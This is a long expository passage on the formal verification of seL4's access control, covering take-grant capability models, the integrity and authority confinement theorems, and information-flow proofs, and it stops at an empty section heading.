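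A program running on seL4 obtains every service by invoking a capability. The kernel keeps capabilities in protected tables called CNodes, and a thread refers to a capability by an index, as with a C-list. Threads exchange messages through kernel objects called endpoints. A capability for an endpoint may allow sending, receiving or both, and some also let the sender attach capabilities to a message.

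### Untyped memory

Most kernels allocate memory for themselves as a side effect of serving programs. When a program maps a page into its address space, the kernel may need a new page table to record where the page is. Elkaduwe (2010), in *A Principled Approach To Kernel Memory Management*, pointed out that the right to map a page therefore sets only a lower limit on the memory the request will use. How much more it uses depends on the layout of the address space. Two programs that hold no capabilities for each other's memory might still compete for kernel memory.

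seL4 never allocates memory in this way. When it starts, it sets aside a fixed amount for its own code, data and stack. It gives the rest to the first program, the resource manager, as capabilities for untyped memory. Each untyped capability covers a region of unused memory and lets its holder convert the region into kernel objects, which seL4 calls retyping. A program that wants a new thread, endpoint or page table must supply the memory for it.

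The kernel allows a retype only under these conditions:

- The new objects fit inside the region.
- They do not overlap one another.
- The region contains no objects from an earlier retype.

If objects could overlap, a program might get the same bytes both as ordinary memory and as a CNode, and could then forge capabilities by writing to those bytes. To check the last condition, the kernel uses a capability derivation tree to record which capabilities came from which others. The holder of an untyped capability can revoke everything derived from it. The kernel then deletes those capabilities, and the region can be reused.

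When a program creates an object, the object receives all the memory it will ever need. An endpoint, for instance, needs a queue of waiting threads, which could grow without limit. The kernel builds the queue by linking the threads' own records, so the endpoint stays the same size.

A program with one untyped capability for 64 kilobytes can therefore make sixteen 4-kilobyte pages, or two smaller untyped regions to pass on, but never more than 64 kilobytes of objects at a time. To use more memory, it must obtain another untyped capability. How much memory a program could ever use is thus a safety question about which untyped capabilities it could obtain. Elkaduwe measured a prototype and found no significant loss of speed from leaving memory management to programs outside the kernel.

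### The model

In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (2007), Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone described how capabilities spread in seL4 and proved limits on that spread. They wrote the model and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program. As far as they knew, nobody had machine-checked a take-grant proof before.

The model treats subjects and objects alike and calls both entities. An entity contains only a set of capabilities. Each capability names one entity and carries some of four rights: Read, Write, Grant and Create. Read and Write apply only to data. Grant lets the holder put capabilities into the named entity, and Create represents the right to retype untyped memory.

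An entity can perform seven operations:

| Operation | What the acting entity must hold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SysNoOP | Nothing | None |
| SysRead | Read over the target | None on the protection state |
| SysWrite | Write over the target | None on the protection state |
| SysCreate | Create over some entity, and Grant over a recipient | Adds an empty entity, and gives the recipient a capability for it with all four rights |
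| SysGrant | Grant over a recipient, and the capability to copy | Gives the recipient a copy with the same rights or fewer |
| SysRemove | Any capability for the target | Deletes one capability from the target |
| SysRevoke | The capability to revoke | Deletes the capabilities derived from it, wherever they are |

Elkaduwe and colleagues planned to match every call in the real kernel to operations in the model. They needed SysNoOP for calls that have no effect on capabilities, such as sending a message that the kernel drops because no receiver is waiting. Other calls need two operations. For example, moving a capability is a SysGrant followed by a SysRemove.

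The main differences from the classical take-grant rules are:

- There is no take right, so only a sender can pass on a capability.
- Creating an entity requires a capability. In the classical model any subject can create as many vertices as it likes, which could not represent a limited supply of memory.
- An entity can hold a capability for itself.
- An entity cannot strip single rights from a capability. It has to delete the capability and replace it with a weaker one.

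SysRemove requires no particular right, and the model does not specify which capabilities SysRevoke deletes. This is safe for proofs about what an entity might gain, because deletion never gives anyone a new capability. But it means the theorems do not guarantee that a program will keep the capabilities it has, and Elkaduwe noted that the model cannot show who might reclaim a resource from whom.

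### Leaks and connections

The proof uses these definitions, for two entities X and Y:

- X can **leak** to Y if X holds a capability for Y that includes Grant.
- X **can leak in future** to Y if some sequence of operations leads to a state in which X can leak to Y.
- X and Y are **connected** if either can leak to the other.

A chain joins X and Y if one can get from X to Y by moving only between connected entities. This relation is the symmetric, reflexive and transitive closure of the leak relation. It is symmetric because the direction of the capabilities does not matter, transitive because a chain can have any length, and reflexive because every entity counts as joined to itself.

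The direction of a connection does not matter because an entity with Grant over itself can reverse its connections. If A has Grant over itself and over B, A can give B a copy of A's capability for itself, and B then has Grant over A. A similar reversal in the take-grant model takes four steps and a new object, because no vertex in that model has an arrow to itself.

The main theorem is that if no chain joins X and Y now, neither will ever be able to leak to the other. As in Lipton and Snyder's theorem for graphs of subjects, searching the current graph for a path is enough.

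### Why chains cannot grow

The proof shows that no single operation can connect two existing entities that were not already connected by a chain. SysNoOP, SysRead and SysWrite do not change any capabilities, and SysRemove and SysRevoke only delete them, so the remaining cases to check are SysGrant and SysCreate.

Suppose that X and Y are not connected, and that a single SysGrant connects them. The operation adds only one capability, so it must have given one of the two, say X, a capability with Grant over Y. Let E be the entity that performed the operation. E needed two things:

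1. To put a capability into X, E needed Grant over X. So E and X were already connected.
2. To give X a capability with Grant over Y, E needed such a capability itself, because a copy never has more rights than the original. So E and Y were already connected.

The chain from X through E to Y therefore existed before the operation. SysGrant can shorten a chain into a direct connection but cannot join entities that had no chain between them.

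SysCreate is harder because it adds a new entity, N. N starts with no capabilities, and only the recipient R holds a capability for it. As with new vertices in the take-grant model, a chain that passes through N must enter from R and return to R, so a shorter chain without N connects the same endpoints.

This argument assumes that no capability for N existed before N did. If a program still held a capability for a deleted object, and the kernel then created N in the same place, the old capability would lead to N and could join two groups that had been separate. Elkaduwe and colleagues call a state sane if every capability points to an existing entity and no unused position holds any capabilities. They proved that the starting state is sane and that every operation keeps it sane. Elkaduwe remarked that such conditions are easy to miss in graph diagrams, because people assume that a new node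 is really new.

Sandhu's analysis of the Schematic Protection Model assumes that subjects create everything first. For seL4 this assumption would exclude some cases, because an entity may have to receive a Create capability before it can create anything. The Isabelle proof therefore handles the operations in whatever order they occur. It shows that one operation cannot create a new chain between existing entities, and from this it follows that no number of operations can. The whole proof is about 2,000 lines long.

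### Where the bound is too loose

Elkaduwe and colleagues described their model as decidable but added that, strictly, they had proved only a safe approximation. A leak is impossible if no chain exists, but it may also be impossible when one does.

For example, suppose A has Grant over B and no entity holds a capability for A. No operation can produce one, because SysGrant only copies existing capabilities and SysCreate makes capabilities only for new entities. B can therefore never leak to A, even though the two are connected. The model also treats every entity as able to act. If two programs have Grant over the same passive object, the model allows a leak between them, which the classical theorem would rule out.

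Elkaduwe and colleagues argued informally that false alarms would be rare. They expected the prediction to be exact in systems where programs can create entities and have Grant over themselves, as is the case in most systems. The exceptions would be small systems that never change, which are easy to analyse in other ways.

### The isolation theorem

The main theorem covers only entities that exist at the start, so it does not directly rule out that an entity created later will give Y something new. Elkaduwe and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about groups of entities.

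The subsystem of an entity consists of that entity and everything joined to it by a chain. A subsystem's authority over a target is the set of rights over that target that its members hold, counting only rights recorded in the protection state. The theorem is that, from any sane state, a subsystem's authority over an existing target never grows, no matter what anyone does or which new entities join the subsystem.

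The proof again depends on two operations, SysGrant and SysCreate. If SysGrant puts a capability into a member of the subsystem, the sender must have Grant over that member, which makes the sender a member too. The subsystem therefore already had the capability. SysCreate adds only a capability for a new entity, which cannot be the target because the target already existed.

Elkaduwe and colleagues worked through a system with five entities. M is the resource manager, A and B are two guest operating systems, and P and Q are regions of untyped memory for A and B respectively. M sets the system up as follows:

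1. M starts with all four rights over itself. It creates A, B, P and Q, and so gets all four rights over each of them.
2. M gives A three capabilities: Grant over A itself, Write over B, and Create over P.
3. M gives B three capabilities: Grant over B itself, Write over A, and Create over Q.
4. M deletes its own capabilities for A, B, P and Q.

Before step 4, M has Grant over all the others, so all five entities form a single subsystem. Afterwards no entity has Grant over any other, so each is a subsystem of its own. The theorem gives these limits on what A's subsystem could ever hold:

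| Target | Limit before step 4 | Limit after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| B | All four rights | Write |
| P | All four rights | Create |
| Q | All four rights | None |

A can still use P to create a new program and give it a copy of the Write capability for B. The new program joins A's subsystem, so the same limits apply to it, and neither A nor the new program can ever use B's memory.

The result depends on M deleting the right capabilities. If M makes a mistake, A may be able to get Create over Q:

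| What remains after setup | How A gets Create over Q |
|---|---|
| M has Grant over A and keeps its capability for Q | M gives A the capability |
| M has Grant over both A and B | M gives B Grant over A, and B gives A the capability |
| A has Grant over B | A gives B Grant over A, and B gives A the capability |
| A and B both have Grant over another program, S | A and B each give S Grant over themselves, S gives B Grant over A, and B gives A the capability |

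The Write capabilities between A and B are harmless in this respect, because Write never moves a capability.

Elkaduwe translated these conditions into rules for the real kernel. Two threads in different subsystems must not have an endpoint through which one can send the other capabilities. The threads must not share a CNode or page table to which either can add entries. Neither thread may hold a capability with Grant over the other. The resource manager for simple systems followed a description in a small language that could not express Grant between subsystems, so whoever wrote the description could not break the rules by accident.

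In the 2007 paper's list of M's operations, M tries to create the four entities using a capability that lacks the Create right, which the model forbids. Elkaduwe's thesis corrected this mistake. The mistake does not affect the isolation result, because that result starts from the finished arrangement.

### Memory and messages

The theorem shows which untyped memory A can use, but not how much. In the model a Create capability never runs out, so A could make any number of entities from P. In the real kernel a retype fails when the region is too small, a detail that Boyton considered irrelevant at this level. The theorem and the kernel's retype rules together therefore limit how much memory A can use.

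The theorem also doesn't keep A's data from B. A may write to B, so it can send B any data it has. Elkaduwe's thesis includes a stricter theorem for cases where this matters. Two entities are linked if either has Read, Write or Grant over the other, and the theorem states that if no chain of links connects two entities, none ever will. In the example, A and B don't meet this condition because of their Write capabilities.

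Both theorems leave out signals through timing. Elkaduwe and colleagues did not believe that a kernel could prevent all of these on ordinary hardware.

### Shared capability storage

In the model, each thread has its own capabilities. In seL4, however, two threads can share a CNode, and a capability that one of them receives is then available to both. Boyton called this "spooky action at a distance". Suppose A has Grant over B but not over C, and B and C share all their storage. When A gives B a capability, C gets it too. Someone who ignored the sharing could wrongly conclude that nothing can pass from A to C.

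The usual remedy is to treat B and C as if they had Grant over each other. Elkaduwe's thesis similarly suggested copying each change to every entity that shares the storage. Boyton accepted that such remedies are sound but found that they made it much harder to connect the model to the kernel. One operation in the kernel could correspond to several in the model, depending on which entities were sharing storage at the time.

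Boyton instead added a fifth right, Store. An entity with Store over another can use every capability in it, including further Store capabilities. Suppose thread T has Store over a CNode K, and K contains a capability with Grant over D. T's own set contains only the capability for K, but T can also use the capability for D, so T can leak to D.

The definition of a leak now has a second part. X can leak to Y if X has Grant over Y, directly or through storage, or if X and Y can both reach the same storage. This connects B and C, so a chain joins A to C and the danger appears in the model.

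Boyton also added an operation that deletes an entity, but only if no capability points to it. This complicates the theorems because the kernel can reuse the deleted entity's place. Suppose no chain joins A and B, the kernel deletes B, and A then creates a new entity in the same place. A is now connected to an entity named B, but has no access to anything the old B contained. Boyton's theorems therefore apply only while the entities they mention continue to exist. Never reusing names would avoid the problem, but Boyton rejected this because a real system that may run indefinitely cannot provide an endless supply of new names.

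Boyton proved that, with these changes, a subsystem's authority still cannot grow. A further theorem covers information flow between subsystems through Read and Write capabilities. If no series of such flows leads from one subsystem to another now, none ever will. Unlike the corresponding theorem in Elkaduwe's thesis, this one accounts for direction, so it can cover a system in which A can send data to B but B cannot reply. The proofs came to about 3,000 lines.

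### No link to the code

These theorems are about a model written by hand to resemble seL4. Elkaduwe and colleagues sketched how to connect it to the kernel with a refinement proof, which would show that every kernel call corresponds to some series of operations in the model. They had not carried out this proof, and Elkaduwe's thesis did not claim that it was feasible.

While working on the link, Boyton and others found a security flaw in an early specification of the kernel. The kernel checked a thread's right to grant a capability only at the start of the operation. If the operation was interrupted and another program revoked the right in the meantime, the kernel still completed the grant. This did not match the model, where a grant happens in a single step, so nothing can come between the check and the transfer. The designers corrected the flaw. Murray found the same kind of flaw in membranes.

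When Klein (2009) and twelve co-authors presented the proof that seL4's C code meets its specification, they also listed its access control as "formally proven to provide strong security guarantees". This phrase is easy to misread as covering the C code, but Boyton's paper of October 2009 still described the refinement from the access control model as incomplete. According to a reply in *Secure Access Controller Artifacts*, a thread on the seL4 forum, the take-grant proofs are still not connected to the others and are more of a conceptual exploration. Sewell and colleagues proved the access control theorems that do hold for the code, and they could not simplify their model when the kernel's details were awkward.

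## The seL4 integrity and authority confinement theorems, 2009 to 2011

The theorems of Sewell and colleagues apply to seL4's C code because of an earlier proof that the code behaves as its specification describes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the seL4 team completed that proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", a marker for a theorem whose proof is incomplete.

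### From the specification to the C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the kernel at three levels of detail:

- The **abstract specification** states what each kernel call does, but not how.
- The **executable specification** adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into Isabelle/HOL.
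- The **C implementation** has 8,700 lines, which the team wrote by hand for speed. The kernel also has 600 lines of assembler, which the proof assumes to be correct.

The scheduler, which chooses the thread that runs next, shows how the levels differ:

| Level | How the kernel chooses a thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract | It picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable | It searches the queues from the highest priority down and picks the first thread that is ready |
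| C | It makes the same search, using pointers and arrays |

A refinement proof shows that the abstract version allows every behaviour of the detailed one. The team used forward simulation. They defined which detailed states represent which abstract states, then proved that whenever the detailed system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step that leads to a matching state. For example, if the executable scheduler picks thread 7, the abstract scheduler could have picked thread 7 too, because it may pick any ready thread. The reverse need not hold, because the abstract scheduler may pick a low-priority thread that the executable one would pass over.

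The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In the model, programs outside the kernel may make any change to memory they can write to, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation must preserve. One is that a thread must be waiting for a reply if a capability for replying to it exists. The whole effort took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Students' projects and work on another version of the kernel had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were simple slips, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

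If the compiler, assembler code, start-up code and hardware all work correctly, the verified kernel never crashes, follows an invalid pointer or enters an endless loop. No program can subvert it with a buffer overflow or a malformed request.

### Correct but not necessarily secure

Code that correctly implements its specification can still be insecure if the specification is insecure. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a cynic might describe their result as a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification.

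seL4's specification did in fact contain security faults. Klein, Murray and colleagues, in *Provable Security*, describe two. A program could turn a read-only capability for a thread into a read-write one, and it could change the system's state through a capability that was supposed to be read-only. The designers had once planned systems that would use these rights. They later found better designs that did not need them, and stopped paying attention to whether the kernel enforced them.

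The functional correctness proof had not revealed either fault, because the code matched the specification. The team found both by comparing the specification with the rules that a capability system should obey. They removed the rights instead of adding checks, and adapted the correctness proof in less than a person-week.

The correctness proof makes it much easier to prove that the kernel is secure. Many security properties have the form "if P is true before a kernel call, then Q is true after it", which logicians call a Hoare triple. Refinement preserves such properties, so one proved of the abstract specification also holds for the C code. The specification is about a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts. In *Provable Security*, Klein and colleagues estimated that without it, the integrity proof would have taken at least 25 person-years.

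### More than one object per capability

In seL4, a capability can authorise changes to objects other than the one it names, unlike in a textbook capability system. When a thread sends a message, its capability for the endpoint authorises changes to four objects: the endpoint, the sending thread, the receiving thread and the memory that holds the receiver's incoming messages. A capability for a page of memory also lets its holder remove the page from an address space, for instance by deleting the capability.

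Sewell and colleagues had to allow for all these effects and for the scale of the system. seL4 on ARM processors had 15 types of capability, and a running system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities.

### Labels and the policy

Their solution was to compare the protection state with a much simpler graph, the policy. The person analysing a system gives each object a label, usually the name of the component it belongs to. A thread and all its private memory and capability storage can share one label. The policy is a set of arrows between labels, and each arrow carries one of seven types of authority:

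| Authority | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read | Reading a page of memory |
| Write | Writing to a page of memory |
| Send | Sending messages through an endpoint |
| Receive | Receiving messages through an endpoint |
| Grant | Attaching capabilities to messages sent through an endpoint |
| Reset | Returning an endpoint to its initial state, which evicts any threads waiting there |
| Everything | Any other power, such as control over a thread, a CNode or untyped memory |

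"Authority" here means only rights of these kinds.

The list is short because components that distrust each other can safely share only a few kinds of object. One component can have the right to send through a shared endpoint while another has the right to receive, and one can write to a shared page while others can only read it. Sharing a CNode with an untrusted partner makes little sense, because seL4 has no safe way to use a capability of unknown type. Sewell and colleagues therefore treated every other power as complete control. Every endpoint capability carries Reset, even if it has no other rights, because it can sometimes cause a reset.

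Later versions of the proof distinguish more types of authority. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) renamed Everything to Control and split Send in two, which gave eight types. *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) lists eleven.

Brecknell's example is a client and a server that share some memory. The client sends requests through one endpoint, and the server signals the client through a second. In the terms of 2011, and leaving out Reset and each component's authority over itself, the policy is:

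| From | Authority | To |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Send | Request endpoint |
| Server | Receive | Request endpoint |
| Server | Send | Signal endpoint |
| Client | Receive | Signal endpoint |
| Client | Read, Write | Shared memory |
| Server | Read, Write | Shared memory |

Each endpoint has its own label. In a comment in NICTA's *Access* (2014), the Isabelle file that contains the definitions, the developers explain that if the policy had a Send arrow straight from the client to the server, the theorem would not establish which of the server's endpoints the client may affect. With a separate label, the client can affect the request endpoint and the server's threads waiting there, but not the endpoints that the server uses internally.

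### Four conditions on a policy

The theorems do not hold for every policy. If a policy let the client give capabilities to the server but had no arrow for one of those capabilities, the client could make the policy false in a single call. Sewell and colleagues therefore required a policy to meet four conditions. These refer to the current subject, the component whose thread is running when the kernel call begins.

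1. The subject has Everything over no label except its own.
2. The subject has every type of authority over its own label.
3. If one component has Grant over an endpoint and another has Receive over it, each has Everything over the other.
4. If an interrupt (a signal from a hardware device) can send a message to an endpoint, the subject has Send over that endpoint.

Condition 1 exists because a subject with complete control over another component could make it do anything, so separating the two would be pointless. Condition 2 is there to let components rearrange their own contents freely.

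Condition 3 has the greatest effect on how people design systems. Suppose that an editor can attach capabilities to the messages it sends to a plugin. There is a problem in each direction:

- **When the editor is the subject,** it can place a capability in the plugin's storage. The kernel records the new capability as derived from the editor's own, so the editor can delete it later. The editor has thus gained some power over the plugin's storage.
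- **When the plugin is the subject,** the editor may already be waiting to send. The kernel transfers the capability during the plugin's call, and the proof attributes everything in a call to the component that made it. The plugin would therefore seem to have created a new right for itself, although the right came from the editor.

Condition 3 requires the editor and the plugin to have Everything over each other, but condition 1 allows a subject to have Everything only over its own label. The two must therefore share a label whenever either is the subject, and the theorem then no longer limits what one can do to the other. The earlier closure over Grant capabilities similarly put them in one group. To keep two components apart, a designer must give them endpoints that carry only data.

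Condition 4 is needed because an interrupt can arrive at any time and wake a thread that is waiting for it. The proof attributes this change to whichever component is running, so the policy must allow that component to make it. Sewell and colleagues hoped to improve on this simple notion of a subject.

### When a state refines a policy

A kernel state refines a policy if the policy meets the four conditions and has an arrow for every authority that exists in the state. The check replaces each object with its label and looks for the resulting arrow in the policy. For example, a client capability to write to the shared memory passes because the policy has a Write arrow from the client to the shared memory. If the client held a capability for one of the server's private pages, the check would fail, because the policy has no arrow from the client to the server.

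The policy is an upper bound on authority, so the state may contain less than the policy allows. If the client deletes its capability for the shared memory, the state still refines the policy.

An analyst who looked only at the capabilities each thread holds would miss some of the authority. A component can also have authority in these ways:

- One of its threads is waiting to finish sending a message. For speed, the kernel does not check the capability again when the transfer completes, so the waiting thread can still send even if someone has since deleted the capability.
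- It holds the capability from which another component's capability was derived, and can therefore revoke it.
- Its page tables already give it access to a page.
- It owns an address space or an interrupt that the kernel's internal tables connect to an object.

The first case resembles the flaw that Boyton and others found in an early specification. Here the definition counts the waiting thread's authority, so the policy has to allow for it.

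### The two theorems

The integrity theorem limits the changes that a kernel call can make. It compares the state before the call with the state after it, and requires the policy to authorise every difference. If the client is the subject, the example gives these results:

| Change during a call by the client | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the client's own objects | Yes | They have the subject's label |
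| New contents in the shared memory | Yes | The client has Write |
| A server thread waiting at the request endpoint receives a message and starts running | Yes | The client has Send |
| A server thread waiting at an internal endpoint receives a message | No | The client has no authority over that endpoint |
| New contents in the server's private memory, except where a message arrives | No | The client has no Write |

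Under the rule for messages, the client can change the receiving thread's registers and message memory only if the transfer is completed and the thread starts running. Other rules cover receiving a message, resetting an endpoint, updating its queue of waiting threads and removing an address space that the subject owns. A separate rule allows changes to the capability derivation tree only within the subject's own label.

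The authority confinement theorem is that the policy still holds after the call. Capabilities can move during the call, but no component gains authority that the policy does not allow it. This is narrower than confinement in Lampson's sense, because the theorem limits only the rights in the policy.

Both theorems have the form of a Hoare triple. If p is the policy, s the state before the call and s′ the state after it, they are:

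| | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | s refines p, and the running thread belongs to p's subject | p authorises every difference between s and s′ |
| Authority confinement | The same | s′ refines p |

Both theorems also assume that the kernel's general invariants hold and that the current thread is active unless the call is an interrupt. The functional correctness proof had already shown that these conditions hold whenever the kernel starts to handle a call, so anyone using the theorems needs to check only the policy and the initial state.

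In the integrity theorem, each change counts as the act of the component that makes it. If the client asks the server to erase a file and the server does so, the server has acted within its own rights, so the erasure is consistent with the theorem.

### From one call to a whole run

Each theorem covers one kernel call, but a program may make millions. Suppose the client makes two calls, which take the system from state s0 to s1 and then to s2. If s0 refines the policy, the integrity theorem limits what the first call can change. Authority confinement shows that s1 also refines the policy, so the integrity theorem applies to the second call too.

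This limits each call separately, but limiting the two together requires integrity to be transitive, meaning that if the policy authorises the change from s0 to s1 and the change from s1 to s2, it also authorises the overall change from s0 to s2. Not every limit is transitive. For example, two calls can each change at most one word of memory but together change two.

Suppose the client's first call delivers a message to a waiting server thread, which starts running. If the second call could put that thread back to sleep, the thread would be asleep in both s0 and s2, but its message memory would have changed. The rule for messages forbids this, so integrity would not be transitive. The developers' proof in NICTA's file uses the fact that a running thread outside the subject's label stays running during the subject's calls.

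Sewell and colleagues proved that integrity is transitive, so repeating the argument extends the limit to any number of calls by the same subject. A program can also write to its own memory without calling the kernel. The 2014 version by Klein and colleagues covers every step of their model of the C-level system, including those that programs take outside the kernel.

In a real system, several components take turns, and a policy may meet the conditions for one subject but not for another. Sewell and colleagues therefore also proved a version for a set of subjects. Brecknell explains that if no component has Everything over another, changing the subject does not affect whether the policy is well-formed. The designer can then check one policy for the whole system, and if the initial state refines that policy, every later state does too.

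### The secure access controller

Many useful systems need a component with power over others. In *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components*, Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone describe a device that connects one user's terminal to one of several networks with different levels of secrecy. The user can switch between networks, but data from one must never reach another. The designers assumed that the networks are malicious and work together, and that the terminal does not pass on what it has received.

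A simplified version has two secret networks, A and B. Network D connects the device to the terminal, and the user selects a network through a web page on network C. The device has four software components:

- The **router** passes data between D and either A or B. It is a copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code, and nobody needs to trust it.
- The **controller** runs the web page. It is also based on Linux and untrusted.
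- The **timer** sends regular ticks to the other three, so that they do not have to share a clock that could carry signals. It is untrusted.
- The **router manager** replaces the router when the user switches networks. It has about 1,500 lines of code and is the only trusted component apart from the kernel.

To switch from B to A, the router manager deletes the router, clears its memory and removes any leftover data from the network card for D. It then creates a new router and gives it capabilities for D and A. No router ever has access to both A and B, but the router manager does.

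Andronick and colleagues first proved the design secure in a simple model of capabilities. They marked data from network A as contaminated, along with anything that read from a contaminated component or was written to by one. They then proved that network B can never become contaminated, which took an inexperienced Isabelle user about six weeks. The proof assumed that the kernel enforces access control and that the router manager follows its described steps. The 2011 theorems prove much of the first assumption.

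While the router connects B to D, the policy in Sewell and colleagues' example gives the components the following authority:

| Component | Authority over other labels | Does the policy meet the conditions with this component as subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Read and Write over B and D; Receive from the timer | Yes |
| Controller | Read and Write over C; Send to the router manager's endpoint; Receive from the timer | Yes |
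| Timer | Send to three endpoints, one for each other component | Yes |
| Router manager | Everything over the router, A, B and D; Receive from the controller and the timer | No |

The router manager breaks condition 1, but the theorems limit what the other three components can do. They show, without any examination of the Linux code, that an attacker who completely takes over the router's copy of Linux still cannot make the router write to network A, change the controller's memory or obtain a capability for A.

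Now suppose that the timer runs, then the controller, the router manager and finally the router:

| Step | Running component | What limits the changes |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | Timer | The theorems |
| s1 to s2 | Controller | The theorems |
| s2 to s3 | Router manager | A separate proof about its code |
| s3 to s4 | Router | The theorems |

If the router manager switches from B to A in the third step, the old policy no longer describes the system, because the new router has access to A. The analyst writes a new policy with the router's arrows pointing to A and D, and the proof about the router manager must show that s3 refines it. The theorems then apply until the router manager next runs.

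Brecknell also describes a way to limit a trusted component. While that component is the subject, the analyst gives it and everything it controls the same label. In this example, the router manager, the router, A, B and D would share a label. The policy would then meet condition 1, and the theorems would show that even a faulty router manager cannot overwrite the controller's private memory or gain access to C. They would not show that the router manager keeps A and B apart, because A and B share a label.

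The complete device still lacked a proof in 2011. Nobody had verified the router manager's code or proved that the device starts in the right state. The device's purpose is to stop secrets from leaking, but the theorems limit only writing and the spread of rights, so its security also depended on a confidentiality proof that did not yet exist.

### Why take-grant did not work directly

Before choosing a fixed policy, the team twice tried to prove that seL4 refines the take-grant model. Both attempts ran into difficulty because one kernel call can do the work of several take-grant steps. Each step has a precondition, such as holding a certain capability, but that capability may have moved or disappeared partway through the kernel call.

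For example, suppose a call moves two capabilities, and in the model the first capability authorises moving the second. The kernel makes its checks at the start and completes the call. In the model, the second move is illegal because the first move has removed the capability that authorises it. The call as a whole may be harmless, but the proof cannot describe it as a series of legal steps.

Because the policy is fixed during the call, the proof only has to show that each capability the kernel adds carries authority the policy already allows. This condition stays the same no matter which capabilities have moved. Sewell and colleagues noted that the take-grant model has a fixed upper bound on what subjects can obtain, and that comparing the kernel with this bound leads to something like their method.

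The policy can also be more precise than the take-grant bound. It can let a trusted component control an untrusted one without allowing the reverse.

### The proof and what it found

Sewell and colleagues worked up from the kernel's lowest-level functions, proving that each one respects integrity and preserves the policy. The proof has 10,500 lines, including the definitions and the access controller example. It took about 10 person-months over four months, although the 2014 account gives 7.4 person-months.

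Working on the abstract specification avoided some awkward details of the C code. The code stores the capability derivation tree as a linked list, so when a subject changes its own capabilities, the kernel may have to update a pointer stored next to another subject's capability, which is a write outside the first subject's label. In the specification, the tree is a map from each capability to its parent, so the same operation changes only the subject's own entries.

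The theorem for the C code therefore limits what the kernel's private data represents, rather than every byte of it. The guarantee for the memory of ordinary programs carries over to the C code exactly.

The team found no behaviour that violated integrity during the proof, and did not have to change the code or the specification. Violations such as the one involving read-only thread capabilities were already known from earlier work. The proof also clarified a known weakness. An optimised way for a client to call a server gave the client so much authority that both had to share a label, so designers could not use this kind of call between components that distrust each other. The team had already planned a replacement.

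The original proof was for 32-bit ARM processors. microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) announced that Ryan Barry had completed the access control proofs for RISC-V, another processor design. According to the seL4 Foundation, the company Proofcraft had also proved integrity for 64-bit ARM by 2026.

### Limits of the theorems

Sewell and colleagues considered the rule about Grant their strongest restriction. It rules out some harmless designs, such as those in which a trusted component gives an untrusted one capabilities that the policy already allows the untrusted one to have. An exception for such designs was difficult to state formally, and the team had not yet needed one.

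The limits are also coarse. The theorem allows a subject to change anything with its own label, and any page with a label it has Write over. An analyst who needs a tighter limit on a particular call has to consult the kernel's detailed specification, which the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

How much the theorems establish therefore depends on the choice of labels. A policy that puts the whole system under one label meets all four conditions, and every state refines it, but it allows every change. More labels make the limits more informative, but the designer must then build a system whose separated components do not need to exchange capabilities. In 2011 the team had not yet applied the theorems to a large system, but they had used the access controller to guide their assumptions and believed that none of those assumptions would rule out a system with the access controller's design.

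## What a confined program can read or signal, 2013 to 2026

The theorems of Sewell and colleagues limit what a component can change and which rights it can gain, but not what information it can obtain. Suppose a badly designed kernel reads the first bit of the server's private memory whenever the client makes a certain call, and returns "success" if the bit is 1 and "error" if it is 0. The call changes only the client's own registers and creates no capabilities, so it is consistent with both theorems, but it gives the client one bit of the server's data.

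In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved a theorem that rules out such leaks in the kernel's C code, which by then had 8,830 lines.

### From rights to flows of information

The proof divides the system into partitions, one for each label in the access policy and one for the scheduler. A partition's "extent" is everything it can learn about directly, by reading it or from the results of kernel calls. Information may flow from partition A to partition B if A can change anything in B's extent.

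For example, suppose B can read one of A's pages, and A can send signals to B. A can change its own page, so information may flow from A to B. No information may flow back, because B can't change anything that A can see. The rule works with whole labels, so B's view includes everything in A, and the theorem does not protect the rest of A from B. To get that protection, a designer has to give the shared page its own label.

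The scheduler may send information to every partition, because a partition can tell when it is running. No partition may send information to the scheduler, which could otherwise relay it to all the others.

### Comparing two runs

The theorem states a form of noninterference called nonleakage, which compares two runs of the same system that start in different states. Suppose B's secret is 0 in one run and 1 in the other, but the scheduler's state and everything that may legitimately influence A are the same in both. Then A's view will be the same in both runs after any number of steps, so A can never work out the secret.

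To prove this, Murray and colleagues used an unwinding condition, which concerns only a single step but is equivalent to the full theorem. Take any partition p and any two states that the system can reach. Suppose that:

1. p's view is the same in both states.
2. The scheduler's private state is the same in both.
3. If the running partition may send information to p, its view is also the same in both.

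The condition is that p's view must still be the same in both runs after the next step. There are three cases:

- **The running partition may not send information to p.** By the integrity theorem, it cannot change anything in p's view. The two views were the same before the step, so they are the same after it.
- **p is the scheduler and another partition is running.** A step lasts until the next timer tick, so the scheduler's record of time moves to that tick whatever the partition does.
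- **The running partition may send information to p.** The proof has to show that the kernel uses no information from elsewhere. This took most of the work.

The last case includes signals from A to B. To deliver one, the kernel has to check whether one of B's threads is waiting, which A must not find out. Murray and colleagues therefore checked every possible state of the receiving endpoint and proved that A sees the same result in each. An ordinary message would reveal whether B is waiting, because its sender waits until the receiver is ready, so the theorem treats a connection for such messages as a flow in both directions.

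The same case covers the switch from one partition to the next, where the proof shows that the old partition leaves nothing in the processor's registers or in a page of memory that all threads share.

### How a specification can hide a leak

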